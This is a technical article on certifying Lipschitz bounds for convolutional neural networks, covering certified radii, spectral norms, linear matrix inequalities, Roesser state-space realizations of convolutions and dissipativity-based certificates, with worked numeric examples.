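# Convolutional networks with Lipschitz bounds from state-space and dissipativity conditions

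## What a Lipschitz bound guarantees and how a convolution can be given one

A convolutional neural network processes a signal, usually an image, by sliding small arrays of learned weights across it and passing the results through simple nonlinear functions, layer after layer. Engineers use such networks to classify photographs, read medical scans and help vehicles and robots sense their surroundings. Changes to the input that are too small for a person to see can switch the class that many of these networks predict. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks built to withstand such changes, traces the discovery of this weakness to two groups working independently in 2013 and 2014. One of the groups already suspected that it arises because each layer can amplify a small change and the amplifications multiply.

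The Lipschitz constant measures the worst amplification. For a function f it is the smallest number L such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′,

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. A Lipschitz bound, written ρ, is any proven upper limit on that constant. The inequality covers every pair of inputs, including all those that nobody has tested, which sets it apart from a record of failed attacks.

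### From a bound to a certified radius

A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. If the network has Lipschitz bound ρ, a perturbation of Euclidean size ε moves the vector of scores by at most ρε. The gap between the top two scores shrinks most when the highest falls and the runner-up rises by ρε/√2 each, which reduces the gap by √2·ρ·ε. If the original gap is larger than this, the label cannot change. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved the condition in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) and built a training method on it. Dividing the original gap by √2·ρ gives the certified radius, the distance within which no perturbation changes the prediction.

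Take ρ = 1 and ε = 36/255, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The required lead is 1.414 × 0.141, or about 0.20. A perturbation of size ε could change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of the 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image by about two thirds of a step each. With ρ = 10, the required lead would be 2.0.

The lead alone does not show how robust a classification is, because multiplying all the scores by ten also multiplies the lead and the Lipschitz constant by ten, which leaves the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues plot an example around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary 56-layer network classified the image with a lead of 10.2, but the lead fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz bound 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

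This kind of certificate guarantees only that the predicted class stays the same within the radius, even if that class is wrong. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that are classified correctly and certified at a chosen ε. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, because the prediction for an image without a certificate may still be stable. A small ρ is not enough to make a network useful, since a constant function has Lipschitz constant zero but cannot distinguish between classes.

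Complete verification and randomized smoothing also provide guarantees. Complete verification determines for each image whether a harmful perturbation exists, a problem that is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, max(0, x). Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote of the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with a stated probability. Once a Lipschitz bound is known, certifying an image requires only one evaluation of the network. The difficulty is finding a bound that is both valid and small.

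### The convolution as a linear map

In a convolutional layer each position of the signal carries a vector, with one entry per channel; a colour image has three channels. In the notation of Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LipKernel*, a one-dimensional layer computes

y[i] = b + K[0]u[s·i] + K[1]u[s·i − 1] + … + K[r]u[s·i − r].

Here u is the input, y is the output and b is the bias, a constant offset. The weights K[0], …, K[r] form the kernel, and each K[t] is a matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The kernel has r + 1 taps, so a kernel of width three has r = 2. The stride s is the number of positions the kernel moves between consecutive outputs. For images there are two indices and two sums, and a 3×3 kernel has r₁ = r₂ = 2. Software usually centres the kernel on the current pixel instead of using only the current and earlier pixels, but this only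 shifts the output.

Near the edge of the image, the formula includes pixels that do not exist. Zero padding treats them as zero. Circular padding wraps the image around, so that the pixel to the left of the first column is the last pixel of the same row. Most networks in use have zero padding, although much of the mathematics is easier with circular padding.

A convolution is linear apart from its bias, which cancels when one output is subtracted from another. Without the bias, the layer multiplies the stacked input by a matrix T to produce the stacked output. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the operator norm, or spectral norm, of T. This is the largest factor by which T stretches any vector, and it equals T's largest singular value. However, T can be inconveniently large. With 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32×32 image, it has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns, or more than four billion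 entries, although the 3×3 kernel has only 36,864 weights.

Circular padding avoids this problem because the Fourier transform then splits T into one small matrix per spatial frequency, here 1,024 matrices of size 64×64. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) shows that the singular values of the layer are those of all the small matrices taken together, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among them.

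Zero padding gives a slightly different norm from circular padding. Suppose the kernel adds each entry to the one before it, y[i] = u[i] + u[i − 1]. With circular padding, a constant signal doubles and the norm is exactly 2. With zero padding, the first entry has only a zero added to it, and the norm is 1.80 for a signal of length 3 and 1.998 for length 32. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) reports that in real layers, too, the gap shrinks as the input grows. It widens with kernel size and stays low in the trained image network ResNet-18. However, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that, for randomly generated filters, the error from applying the circular formula to other paddings rose steeply with the number of channels. Those errors are absolute, and the norms of random filters also grow with the number of channels,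 so the relative error may be milder. A certificate must still hold for the padding the network uses.

The estimate must also be an upper bound. The power method, the usual quick way to estimate a largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives too small a ρ and hence too large a radius. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, avoid this by repeatedly multiplying a matrix by its own transpose and taking norms. Every intermediate value is a valid upper bound for both paddings.

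### Whole networks

Computing the Lipschitz constant is thus tractable for a single layer but not for a network. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two layers of weights with ReLU between them, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that with three layers even approximating the constant within a fixed factor is NP-hard. They also show that exact computation remains hard, in the sense of parameterized complexity, when the input has few dimensions. Under a standard complexity assumption, going through all the regions on which the network is linear is essentially the best general method.

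That leaves upper bounds, the simplest of which is the product of the layers' norms. ReLU, tanh and most other activations have Lipschitz constant 1, so they add no factor. The product is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most comes out, after the activation, along the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux calculate that for random directions in wide layers, each dominated by a single singular value, the product is too large by a factor of about π per activation. For five linear layers with four activations between them, that makes it nearly a hundred times too large. They present this idealized case as the most improvement one could hope for. Measured gaps are also large. In an ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues found their bound to be about 40 times the largest gradient they could find. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional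 Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) used a linear program that is generally tighter than the product, but its bound for the image classifier AlexNet was still about three orders of magnitude above the numerical estimate. Numerical searches give only lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, so part of each gap may come from the search falling short of the true value.

### Three ways to impose a bound

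A Lipschitz bound computed after training is usually too large to certify much, so researchers build the bound into the network. One approach limits each layer's spectral norm, for instance by dividing the kernel by that norm, so that each layer's Lipschitz constant and the product of these constants are at most 1. This can shrink the gradients needed for training. A second approach avoids this by making each layer orthogonal, so that it preserves the Euclidean norm of every input. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, do this for circular convolutions, one frequency at a time.

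Both approaches inherit the product's blindness to what happens between layers. The third imposes a linear matrix inequality (LMI) that takes in the activation and lets neighbouring layers share information about directions. Pauli and colleagues give a small example, a network with one input, two hidden units and one output that imitates a cosine:

f(u) = tanh(1 − u) − tanh(−1 − u) − 0.5.

Each of the two weight matrices of f has norm √2, so the product bound is 2. But the slope of f is the difference of two tanh slopes, each between 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed 1 in size. The LMI gives a bound of exactly 1. Dividing both weight matrices by √2 would make each layer 1-Lipschitz, but it would also limit the network's slope to 1/2, while the cosine it has to fit reaches a slope of 1. The loose product bound then reduces accuracy as well as certified radius, because the designer must exclude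 networks that already satisfy the desired Lipschitz bound.

### Matrix inequalities in the smallest case

An LMI requires a symmetric matrix M, whose entries are constants plus multiples of the unknowns, to have no negative eigenvalue. The condition is written M ⪰ 0 and means that zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every vector z. A semidefinite program (SDP) minimizes a linear objective subject to such conditions. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is global.

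Consider a layer with one input, one weight w and a ReLU. For this layer the condition that Pauli and colleagues use for fully connected layers reduces to a matrix with two rows,

M = [ ρ², −λw ; −λw, 2λ − 1 ] ⪰ 0,

where the semicolon separates the rows and λ > 0 is a free number, called a multiplier. Let Δu and Δy be the differences between two inputs and between the two resulting outputs. Applying M to the vector (Δu, Δy) gives

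ρ²Δu² − 2λwΔuΔy + (2λ − 1)Δy² ≥ 0.

The slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so Δy has the same sign as wΔu and is no larger in magnitude. Therefore 2λΔy(wΔu − Δy) ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives the Lipschitz bound ρ²Δu² − Δy² ≥ 0.

To check M ⪰ 0 by hand one uses the Schur complement. A symmetric matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), where c > 0, has no negative eigenvalue exactly when a − b²/c ≥ 0; completing the square shows why. The same rule holds for blocks, with BC⁻¹Bᵀ in place of b²/c. Here it demands λ > 1/2 and

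ρ² ≥ λ²w²/(2λ − 1).

For w = 3 and λ = 2, this gives ρ² = 12, a valid bound of about 3.46. For λ = 1, it gives ρ² = 9, so the bound is 3, which is the true constant. Solving the SDP with ρ² and λ as unknowns gives this second result automatically. Control engineers mostly use the Schur complement in the other direction, to turn a condition containing squares and inverses into one that is linear in the unknowns.

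### Constraints that hold by construction

The SDP certifies fixed weights, but training changes the weights at every step, so the inequality has to be enforced during training. A penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows as the weights leave the permitted set. It does not guarantee that the weights end up in the set, so the finished network still needs a separate certificate. A projection moves the weights back into the set after a step, and a barrier term makes the loss grow without bound as the weights approach the edge of the set. Both can enforce the constraint, but Pauli and colleagues describe them as computationally demanding for LMIs. The optimizer can also keep each update within the set of orthogonal matrices, but Brau and colleagues know of no such update that acts directly on convolution kernels.

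A direct parameterization makes training unconstrained. The optimizer adjusts free variables φ, and a fixed formula maps every value of φ to weights that satisfy the inequality. For the single weight above, one such formula is w = 2ρz/(1 + z²), which gives |w| ≤ ρ for every real z and can reach every permitted w. Standard gradient descent can then run on z without tuning a penalty or correcting the weights afterwards. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, found a matrix version for whole networks and showed that it is complete, meaning that it can represent every network satisfying the SDP-based bound it builds on. A formula that reached only part of the permitted set would lose some of the extra freedom that the LMI allows.

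The kernel formula for a convolution is a sum over neighbouring pixels and does not provide a matrix of manageable size on which to impose an LMI. Pauli and colleagues therefore first write the layer as a state-space system, a recursion that stores what it still needs from earlier pixels. For images they use the Roesser model, which has one state moving along each axis. The size of the system's matrices depends on the kernel and the channels, not on the image, so the inequality for the 64-channel layer above has a few hundred rows instead of tens of thousands. This inequality can certify a Lipschitz bound for one layer, and a chain of them can certify one for a trained network. To build the bound into a network, one must solve the inequality in reverse, for kernels that satisfy it whatever the free variables are. Only then can one measure how close the bounds come to the true constants and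 how much computing time they take.

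## Writing a convolution as a state-space system

A state-space system works through a signal one position at a time. At each position it computes an output from the current input and from a stored vector, the state, and then it updates the state for the next position. In one dimension the two equations are

x[i+1] = Ax[i] + Bu[i],

y[i] = Cx[i] + Du[i] + b,

where x is the state and A, B, C and D are fixed matrices. Because the same four matrices act at every position, a condition on them covers the whole signal, however long it is. A convolution fits this form because each output depends on the current input and only r earlier ones, so a finite memory is enough. Engineers call such a map a finite impulse response filter: a single non-zero input affects at most r + 1 outputs and then has no further effect.

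### One axis: storing past inputs

The simplest state is a list of the last r inputs, oldest first. Pauli and colleagues use this state in *LipKernel*, with the matrices

A = [ 0, I ; 0, 0 ], B = [ 0 ; I ], C = [ K[r], …, K[1] ], D = K[0],

where each I is an identity matrix of the size that fits. Multiplying the state by A moves every stored input up one place, discards the oldest and leaves the last place empty. B writes the current input into that place. Neither matrix contains any weights. The kernel is entirely in C, which multiplies each stored input by its tap, and in D, which multiplies the current input. With c_in input channels the state has r·c_in entries. It starts at zero, which has the same effect as zero padding before the first input.

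Take the two-tap filter y[i] = 2u[i] − u[i−1]. Its state is a single number, and A = 0, B = 1, C = −1 and D = 2. For the input 5, 1, 4, followed by a zero, the recursion gives these values:

| i | Input u[i] | State x[i] | Output 2u[i] − x[i] | Next state x[i+1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

A two-tap filter stores only one past input, so A has nothing to shift. A three-tap filter stores two, and A = [ 0, 1 ; 0, 0 ] moves the newer one into the older one's place. After the inputs 5 and 1, the state is (5, 1). When the input 4 arrives, A turns the state into (1, 0) and B adds (0, 4), so the next state is (1, 4).

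The last output in the table, −4, appears after the signal has ended, while the memory empties. Full zero padding keeps such outputs, while "same" padding discards them to return as many outputs as inputs. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, prove their bounds for full padding and point out that they also cover the other cases, since removing entries from a signal cannot increase its norm.

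The system could also multiply each input by the taps on arrival and store partial sums of future outputs. For the same two-tap filter, this means x[i+1] = −u[i] and y[i] = x[i] + 2u[i]. After the input 5, the state is −5 instead of 5, and the next output is again −5 + 2 = −3. With c_out output channels, this state has r·c_out entries, so it is smaller than the state that stores past inputs when a layer has fewer output channels than input channels.

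In control theory, a realization of a one-dimensional system is minimal, meaning that no other realization has a smaller state, exactly when it meets two conditions. Inputs must be able to bring the system to any state, and any two different states must lead to different outputs for the same later inputs. A state that lists the past r inputs always meets the first condition, because r inputs can fill it with any values. It meets the second only if K[r], the tap that multiplies the oldest input, has full column rank, so that any change in that input changes the output. Most kernels satisfy this rank condition when c_in ≤ c_out, but none can when c_in > c_out.

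### Two axes: the Roesser model

In an image each pixel has a neighbour above it and a neighbour to its left, and a system that works through the image must receive information from both. In 1975 Roesser published a model for this purpose in *A discrete state-space model for linear image processing*. Let i₁ count rows downwards and i₂ count columns to the right. Of the model's two states, x₁ moves down the image and x₂ moves across it:

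x₁[i₁+1, i₂] = A₁₁x₁[i₁, i₂] + A₁₂x₂[i₁, i₂] + B₁u[i₁, i₂],

x₂[i₁, i₂+1] = A₂₁x₁[i₁, i₂] + A₂₂x₂[i₁, i₂] + B₂u[i₁, i₂],

y[i₁, i₂] = C₁x₁[i₁, i₂] + C₂x₂[i₁, i₂] + Du[i₁, i₂] + b.

The matrices A, B and C of the whole system consist of these blocks. The state x₁ is zero along the top edge, and x₂ is zero along the left edge. At each pixel, x₁ can depend only on pixels in the rows above, as far right as the current column, and x₂ can depend only on pixels in the columns to the left, as far down as the current row. Together with the current pixel, these pixels cover everything above and to the left, which is the region from which the kernel formula takes its inputs. The recursion starts at the top left by convention, and any other corner would work equally well.

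Gramlich, Pauli and colleagues first analysed convolutional networks in this way almost half a century later, in *Convolutional Neural Networks as 2-D systems* (2023). They proved that every two-dimensional convolutional layer has a Roesser realization and gave a simple one whose two states are lists of past pixels. For a kernel with r₁ = r₂ = r, the state x₁ holds the pixels under the kernel from earlier rows, and x₂ holds those from earlier columns. As in one dimension, A and B only move entries around, while C and D hold the kernel. The drawback is size, because each state has c_in·r(r + 1) entries and many pixels appear in both. A 3×3 layer with 64 input channels would need 768 state entries in total.

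For practical use, Gramlich and colleagues therefore recommended a robust control toolbox that treats the delays along the two axes as symbolic variables and searches for a smaller realization. The search works but is slow, and three of the same authors, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), report in *State space representations of the Roesser type for convolutional layers* that it does not scale to the convolutional layers of current networks. They replaced it with a formula that copies the kernel entries directly into the matrices. Varoufakis, Paraskevopoulos and Antoniou had published essentially the same realization in 1987 for filters with one input and one output channel, and the 2024 paper extends it to any number of channels.

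### The realization of a 3×3 kernel

The compact realization combines the two kinds of memory from the one-dimensional case. The state x₂ stores past inputs along each row, and x₁ stores partial sums of future outputs down each column. For a 3×3 kernel, each state has two blocks. The blocks of x₂ are v, the pixel two columns to the left, and w, the pixel one column to the left. The blocks of x₁ are p and q. The following table contains all four matrices. Each row shows how to compute one quantity from those in the column headings.

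| | p | q | v | w | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| next p | 0 | 0 | K[2,2] | K[2,1] | K[2,0] |
| next q | I | 0 | K[1,2] | K[1,1] | K[1,0] |
| next v | 0 | 0 | 0 | I | 0 |
| next w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | I |
| y | 0 | I | K[0,2] | K[0,1] | K[0,0] |

A is the 4×4 block at the top left. B is the column to its right, C is the row below it, and D is the entry K[0,0] in the bottom right corner. The "next" values of p and q belong to the pixel below, and those of v and w belong to the pixel on the right.

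In the row for p, the system weights three neighbouring pixels of one image row with the last row of the kernel. One image row down, it adds the pixels in the same three columns, weighted with the middle row of the kernel, to give q. One row further down, at the current row, it adds the three pixels weighted with the first row of the kernel, which completes the output as a sum of nine terms.

We can see how one tap takes effect by using a one-channel image that is zero except for u[0, 0] = 1. The output should be a copy of the kernel, so the tap K[2, 1] must appear two rows down and one column to the right of that pixel.

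- From pixel (0, 0), B₂ writes the value 1 into w, and x₂ carries it to pixel (0, 1).
- At (0, 1), A₁₂ multiplies it by K[2, 1] and adds the product to p, which x₁ carries down to (1, 1). In the same step A₁₂ puts K[1, 1] into q.
- At (1, 1), the output is q = K[1, 1], as it should be. The identity block in A₁₁ moves K[2, 1] from p to q and down to (2, 1).
- At (2, 1), C₁ reads out q, and the output is K[2, 1].

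A larger kernel follows the same pattern, with r₁ blocks of partial sums in x₁ and r₂ stored pixels in x₂. The block A₂₁ is always zero because x₂ stores only inputs from its own row and doesn't depend on the partial sums.

Unlike in the one-dimensional realization, kernel weights also appear in A and B, in the blocks A₁₂ and B₁. This complicates the design of new layers, because the unknown weights affect both the output and the evolution of the state. Certifying a trained layer is no harder, because its weights are known. The recursion is used for proofs, and the network still computes an ordinary convolution at run time, so the choice of realization does not slow it down.

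### Why the two descriptions agree

Tracing one pixel explains the mechanism, and a calculation with transfer functions proves it for all taps together. Write z₁⁻¹ for a delay of one row and z₂⁻¹ for a delay of one column. The convolution then multiplies the input by

G(z₁, z₂) = sum over all j₁ and j₂ of K[j₁, j₂] · z₁^(−j₁) · z₂^(−j₂).

In the state equations, let Z be the matrix that advances x₁ by one row and x₂ by one column. It is diagonal, with z₁ in the places that belong to x₁ and z₂ in those that belong to x₂. Without the bias the equations read Zx = Ax + Bu and y = Cx + Du. Solving the first for x and inserting the result into the second gives

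G(z₁, z₂) = C(Z − A)⁻¹B + D.

It remains to show that the two expressions for G are the same. Because A₂₁ = 0, the matrix Z − A is block triangular, so one can invert it block by block. The result has four terms, and for the 3×3 kernel each of them supplies a different group of taps:

| Term | Taps it supplies |
|---|---|
| D | K[0,0] |
| C₂(z₂I − A₂₂)⁻¹B₂ | K[0,1]z₂⁻¹ + K[0,2]z₂⁻² |
| C₁(z₁I − A₁₁)⁻¹B₁ | K[1,0]z₁⁻¹ + K[2,0]z₁⁻² |
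| C₁(z₁I − A₁₁)⁻¹A₁₂(z₂I − A₂₂)⁻¹B₂ | the four taps with j₁ ≥ 1 and j₂ ≥ 1 |

The inverses produce finitely many delays, because A₁₁ and A₂₂ only shift entries, and after r₁ or r₂ shifts nothing is left. For the 3×3 kernel, (z₂I − A₂₂)⁻¹B₂ is the column (z₂⁻², z₂⁻¹), so x₂ contains the input delayed by two columns and by one column. The row C₁(z₁I − A₁₁)⁻¹ is (z₁⁻², z₁⁻¹). Multiplying the 2×2 block A₁₂ by this row on the left and by the column on the right gives each of its taps the correct pair of delays.

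### How many states a convolution needs

The state x₁ has c_out·r₁ entries and x₂ has c_in·r₂, so the total is

n = c_out·r₁ + c_in·r₂.

A 3×3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has 256 state entries, a third of the 768 that the simple realization needs.

The abstract of the 2024 paper gives a different total, c_in·r₁ + c_out·r₂, which is the count for the same construction with the axes exchanged, so that the system stores inputs down the columns and partial sums along the rows. The two totals differ by (c_out − c_in)(r₁ − r₂), which is zero for square kernels and for layers with equal numbers of input and output channels. Otherwise, the total is smaller when the partial sums run along the shorter side of the kernel if the layer has more output than input channels, and along the longer side if it has fewer. For example, with 3 input channels, 64 output channels and a 2×3 kernel,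 r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 2, so c_out·r₁ + c_in·r₂ gives 64 + 6 = 70 entries. Exchanging the axes would give 3 + 128 = 131.

Pauli and colleagues prove that n is the smallest possible number when c_in = c_out and the last tap K[r₁, r₂] has full rank. With one channel, full rank just means that this corner entry of the kernel is nonzero. Trained weights will normally satisfy the rank condition, since a square matrix drawn at random from a continuous distribution has full rank with probability one.

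Setting the two delays equal, z₁ = z₂, reduces the result to one dimension. The 3×3 kernel becomes a one-dimensional filter with five taps. Each tap is the sum of the entries on one antidiagonal of the kernel, and the last tap is K[2, 2] alone. Any Roesser realization of the kernel becomes a realization of this filter with the same number of state entries. By the one-dimensional test, a filter with r₁ + r₂ delays and a last tap of full rank c needs at least c(r₁ + r₂) state entries, which equals n when c_in = c_out = c.

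When the numbers of channels differ, the argument still gives a lower bound of min(c_in, c_out)·(r₁ + r₂), provided the last tap has the highest rank its shape allows, but the compact realization can be far larger than this bound. For example, the first layer of an image network might have 3 colour channels, 64 output channels and a 3×3 kernel. The compact realization then has 128 + 6 = 134 entries, most of them partial sums for the 64 outputs. The simple realization of Gramlich and colleagues has only 36, because it stores pixels with three values each. Removing the pixels that it stores twice leaves the eight earlier pixels under the kernel, or 24 entries. The minimum for this layer therefore lies between 12 and 24, so the compact realization is more than five times larger than necessary. For such layers, comparing the alternatives is worthwhile if the size of the resulting matrix inequality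 matters.

No general method settles these cases. Researchers have proposed several two-dimensional versions of the two conditions in the one-dimensional test, but none is equivalent to minimality. Finding the smallest realization of an arbitrary two-dimensional system has been an open problem for decades, and Pauli and colleagues name the case of unequal channel numbers as the next step. Gramlich and colleagues found in experiments that a realization with redundant states can lead to a tighter Lipschitz bound than the smallest one.

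### Stride, dilation and more axes

A layer with stride 2 computes outputs only at every second row and column. Moving its input by one pixel does not simply move its output, so a recursion that advances one pixel at a time with fixed matrices cannot describe it. Moving the input by two pixels moves the output by one position, so the layer becomes a convolution with stride 1 if each 2×2 patch of pixels is collected into one input vector with four times as many channels. This rearrangement preserves the Euclidean norm and therefore the layer's Lipschitz constant.

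For a 3×3 kernel with stride 2, let the input vector at position (i₁, i₂) contain, in this order, the pixels

u[2i₁−1, 2i₂−1], u[2i₁−1, 2i₂], u[2i₁, 2i₂−1], u[2i₁, 2i₂].

The matrix D is then [ K[1,1], K[1,0], K[0,1], K[0,0] ], which handles the four taps that fall within the current patch. The other five taps reach into earlier patches. The state x₂ stores the two nearest pixels of the patch on the left, and C₂ = [ K[1,2], K[0,2] ] weights them. The state x₁ carries a single partial sum from the patch above, with terms given by B₁ = [ 0, 0, K[2,1], K[2,0] ] and A₁₂ = [ 0, K[2,2] ]. (The worked example in the 2024 paper swaps the second and third pixels of the patch and places the patch one pixel later along each axis. The order and position given here are the ones that reproduce the kernel formula.) The state has c_out + 2c_in entries, or 192 for 64 input and 64 output channels, compared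 with 256 for stride 1, but the input vector grows from 64 entries to 256.

A simpler way to bound a strided layer is to bound the same convolution with stride 1, because skipping outputs cannot increase the norm. However, this bound can be quite loose. The norm of the earlier example, y[i] = u[i] + u[i−1], approaches 2 on long signals. With stride 2, each input contributes to only one output, so the system needs no state and its norm is that of D = [ 1, 1 ], which is √2 (about 1.41). The patch construction accounts for this reduction. In general, the system needs no state when the stride equals the kernel width along both axes.

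Dilation spreads the taps of a kernel apart, so that a 3×3 kernel with one skipped pixel between neighbouring taps covers a 5×5 area. The construction fills the gaps with zeros and treats the result as an ordinary 5×5 kernel with r₁ = r₂ = 4. With 64 input and 64 output channels, the number of state entries doubles from 256 to 512, although the number of weights stays the same. The last tap of the enlarged kernel is still the original K[2, 2]. If K[2, 2] has full rank, the minimality theorem applies and 512 is the smallest possible number of state entries. The recursion processes every pixel, including those that the current output skips, and must store them for later outputs.

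Videos and three-dimensional medical scans require convolutions along three axes. The realization then has one state for each axis. As before, x₁ stores partial sums, and the remaining states together store the past inputs within the current two-dimensional slice. For a 2×2×2 kernel, x₁ has c_out entries. The state x₃ stores the previous input along the third axis, which makes c_in entries. The state x₂ must store two inputs, the previous one along the second axis and that one's own predecessor along the third, so it has 2c_in entries. The general formula in the 2024 paper gives only c_in for x₂, in conflict with the matrices of the paper's own example. For d axes the construction actually needs

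n = c_out·r₁ + c_in·[(r₂ + 1)(r₃ + 1)⋯(r_d + 1) − 1]

entries. For two axes this is the earlier formula. With three axes, a 3×3×3 kernel and 64 channels on each side, it gives 128 + 512 = 640.

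## Certifying a single convolutional layer

The recursion for y[i] = 2u[i] − u[i−1] produced an output of −4 at a position where the input was zero, because the state had stored the input 4 from the previous step. No factor ρ makes |y[i]| ≤ ρ|u[i]| true at that position, so comparing output with input one position at a time cannot prove a Lipschitz bound. A proof must also account for what the state stores. Dissipativity theory, from control engineering, is a standard way to do this.

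### Supply and storage

For two inputs to the same layer, Δu, Δx and Δy denote the differences between the inputs, the states and the outputs. The bias b cancels, so the differences satisfy the state equations without it. A supply rate s(Δu, Δy) is a quadratic expression in the input and output differences at one position. A layer is incrementally dissipative with respect to s if, for every pair of inputs and every stretch of positions starting at the first position, the sum of s over the stretch is at least zero. For images, the stretch is a rectangle starting at the top left corner.

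The supply rate determines what this property means. If s = ρ²‖Δu‖² − ‖Δy‖², then ρ is a Lipschitz bound. In *LipKernel*, Pauli and colleagues use the more general form

s(Δu, Δy) = ΔuᵀX_inΔu − ΔyᵀX_outΔy,

where the gain matrices X_in and X_out are positive definite and have one row per input or output channel. They give some directions in channel space more weight than others. A designer could, for example, count disturbances in one colour channel more heavily than in the rest. Setting X_in = ρ²I and X_out = I gives the Lipschitz bound again. This is the case that matters for a layer on its own, and the others become useful when layers are joined.

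Nobody can check the sum for every pair of inputs directly. Dissipativity theory replaces it with an inequality for a single step. Choose a positive definite matrix P, the storage matrix, and assign the stored quantity V(Δx) = ΔxᵀPΔx to each state difference. Suppose that at every position

V(Δx[i+1]) ≤ V(Δx[i]) + s(Δu[i], Δy[i]).

The stored quantity can then grow by no more than the supply at that position. Add these inequalities for i = 0, …, N − 1. Each intermediate V(Δx[i]) appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

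V(Δx[N]) − V(Δx[0]) ≤ s(Δu[0], Δy[0]) + … + s(Δu[N−1], Δy[N−1]).

Both recursions start from a zero state, so V(Δx[0]) = 0, and V(Δx[N]) cannot be negative because P is positive definite. The supplies therefore sum to at least zero for every N. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2022) use this argument for one-dimensional filters in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*. Engineers often call s the energy supplied and V the energy stored, although neither is a physical quantity in a neural network.

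### The inequality along one axis

The next state difference is AΔx + BΔu, and for a convolution without an activation the output difference is CΔx + DΔu. Inserting both into the one-step inequality makes it quadratic in Δx and Δu. It holds for all their values exactly when

[ P, 0 ; 0, X_in ] − [ A, B ; C, D ]ᵀ [ P, 0 ; 0, X_out ] [ A, B ; C, D ] ⪰ 0.

The first matrix contains the storage before the step and the weighted input. The product after the minus sign contains the storage after the step and the weighted output. For a trained layer, A, B, C and D are known, so the entries are linear in P, X_in and X_out. The condition is therefore an LMI, and an SDP solver can search for the P that gives the smallest ρ².

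For a filter with two taps one can do the search by hand. Let y[i] = au[i] + bu[i−1] with a and b both nonzero. Then A = 0, B = 1, C = b and D = a, and the LMI becomes

[ P − b², −ab ; −ab, ρ² − P − a² ] ⪰ 0.

By the Schur complement, this requires P > b² and

ρ² ≥ a² + P + a²b²/(P − b²).

A large P makes the second term large, and a P close to b² makes the third term large. The sum is smallest where (P − b²)² = a²b², so the best choice is

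P = b² + |ab|, which gives ρ² = a² + 2|ab| + b² and ρ = |a| + |b|.

No bound smaller than |a| + |b| can hold for signals of every length. The two terms of the filter reinforce each other at every position except the ends if the signal is constant and a and b have the same sign, or if the signal alternates between 1 and −1 and the signs differ. As such a signal gets longer, the ratio of the output norm to the input norm approaches |a| + |b|.

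For the taps (2, −1), this gives P = 3 and ρ = 3. The table tracks the stored quantity for the earlier input 5, 1, 4, 0, which now represents the difference between two inputs. Each row starts with the stored quantity at that position, adds the supply and subtracts what the state passes on.

| i | Δu | Δy | Stored before, 3Δx[i]² | Supply, 9Δu² − Δy² | Stored after, 3Δx[i+1]² | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
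| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 125 | 75 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | 75 | 0 | 3 | 72 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 95 | 48 | 50 |
| 3 | 0 | −4 | 48 | −16 | 0 | 32 |

At the last position the supply is negative, but its magnitude is less than the 48 in storage. The supplies sum to 204, which is 378 (nine times the squared norm of the input) minus 174 (the squared norm of the output).

The amount left over is 2(Δx + Δu)² in every row. It is zero only when each input is the negative of the previous one, so the certificate also identifies alternating signals as the worst for this filter.

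### Two axes

In the Roesser model the two states at a pixel move on to different places, x₁ to the pixel below and x₂ to the pixel on the right. Gramlich and colleagues therefore give each state its own storage function. With V₁(Δx₁) = Δx₁ᵀP₁Δx₁ and V₂(Δx₂) = Δx₂ᵀP₂Δx₂, the inequality at pixel (i₁, i₂) is

V₁(Δx₁[i₁+1, i₂]) + V₂(Δx₂[i₁, i₂+1]) ≤ V₁(Δx₁[i₁, i₂]) + V₂(Δx₂[i₁, i₂]) + s(Δu[i₁, i₂], Δy[i₁, i₂]).

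When this inequality is summed over a rectangle of pixels, the V₁ terms cancel down each column, because the term leaving one pixel is the term entering the pixel below. The V₂ terms cancel along each row in the same way, so only the terms at the edges of the rectangle remain. The terms entering at the top and left are zero because the states start at zero there, and the terms leaving at the bottom and right are nonnegative. As before, the supplies therefore add up to at least zero.

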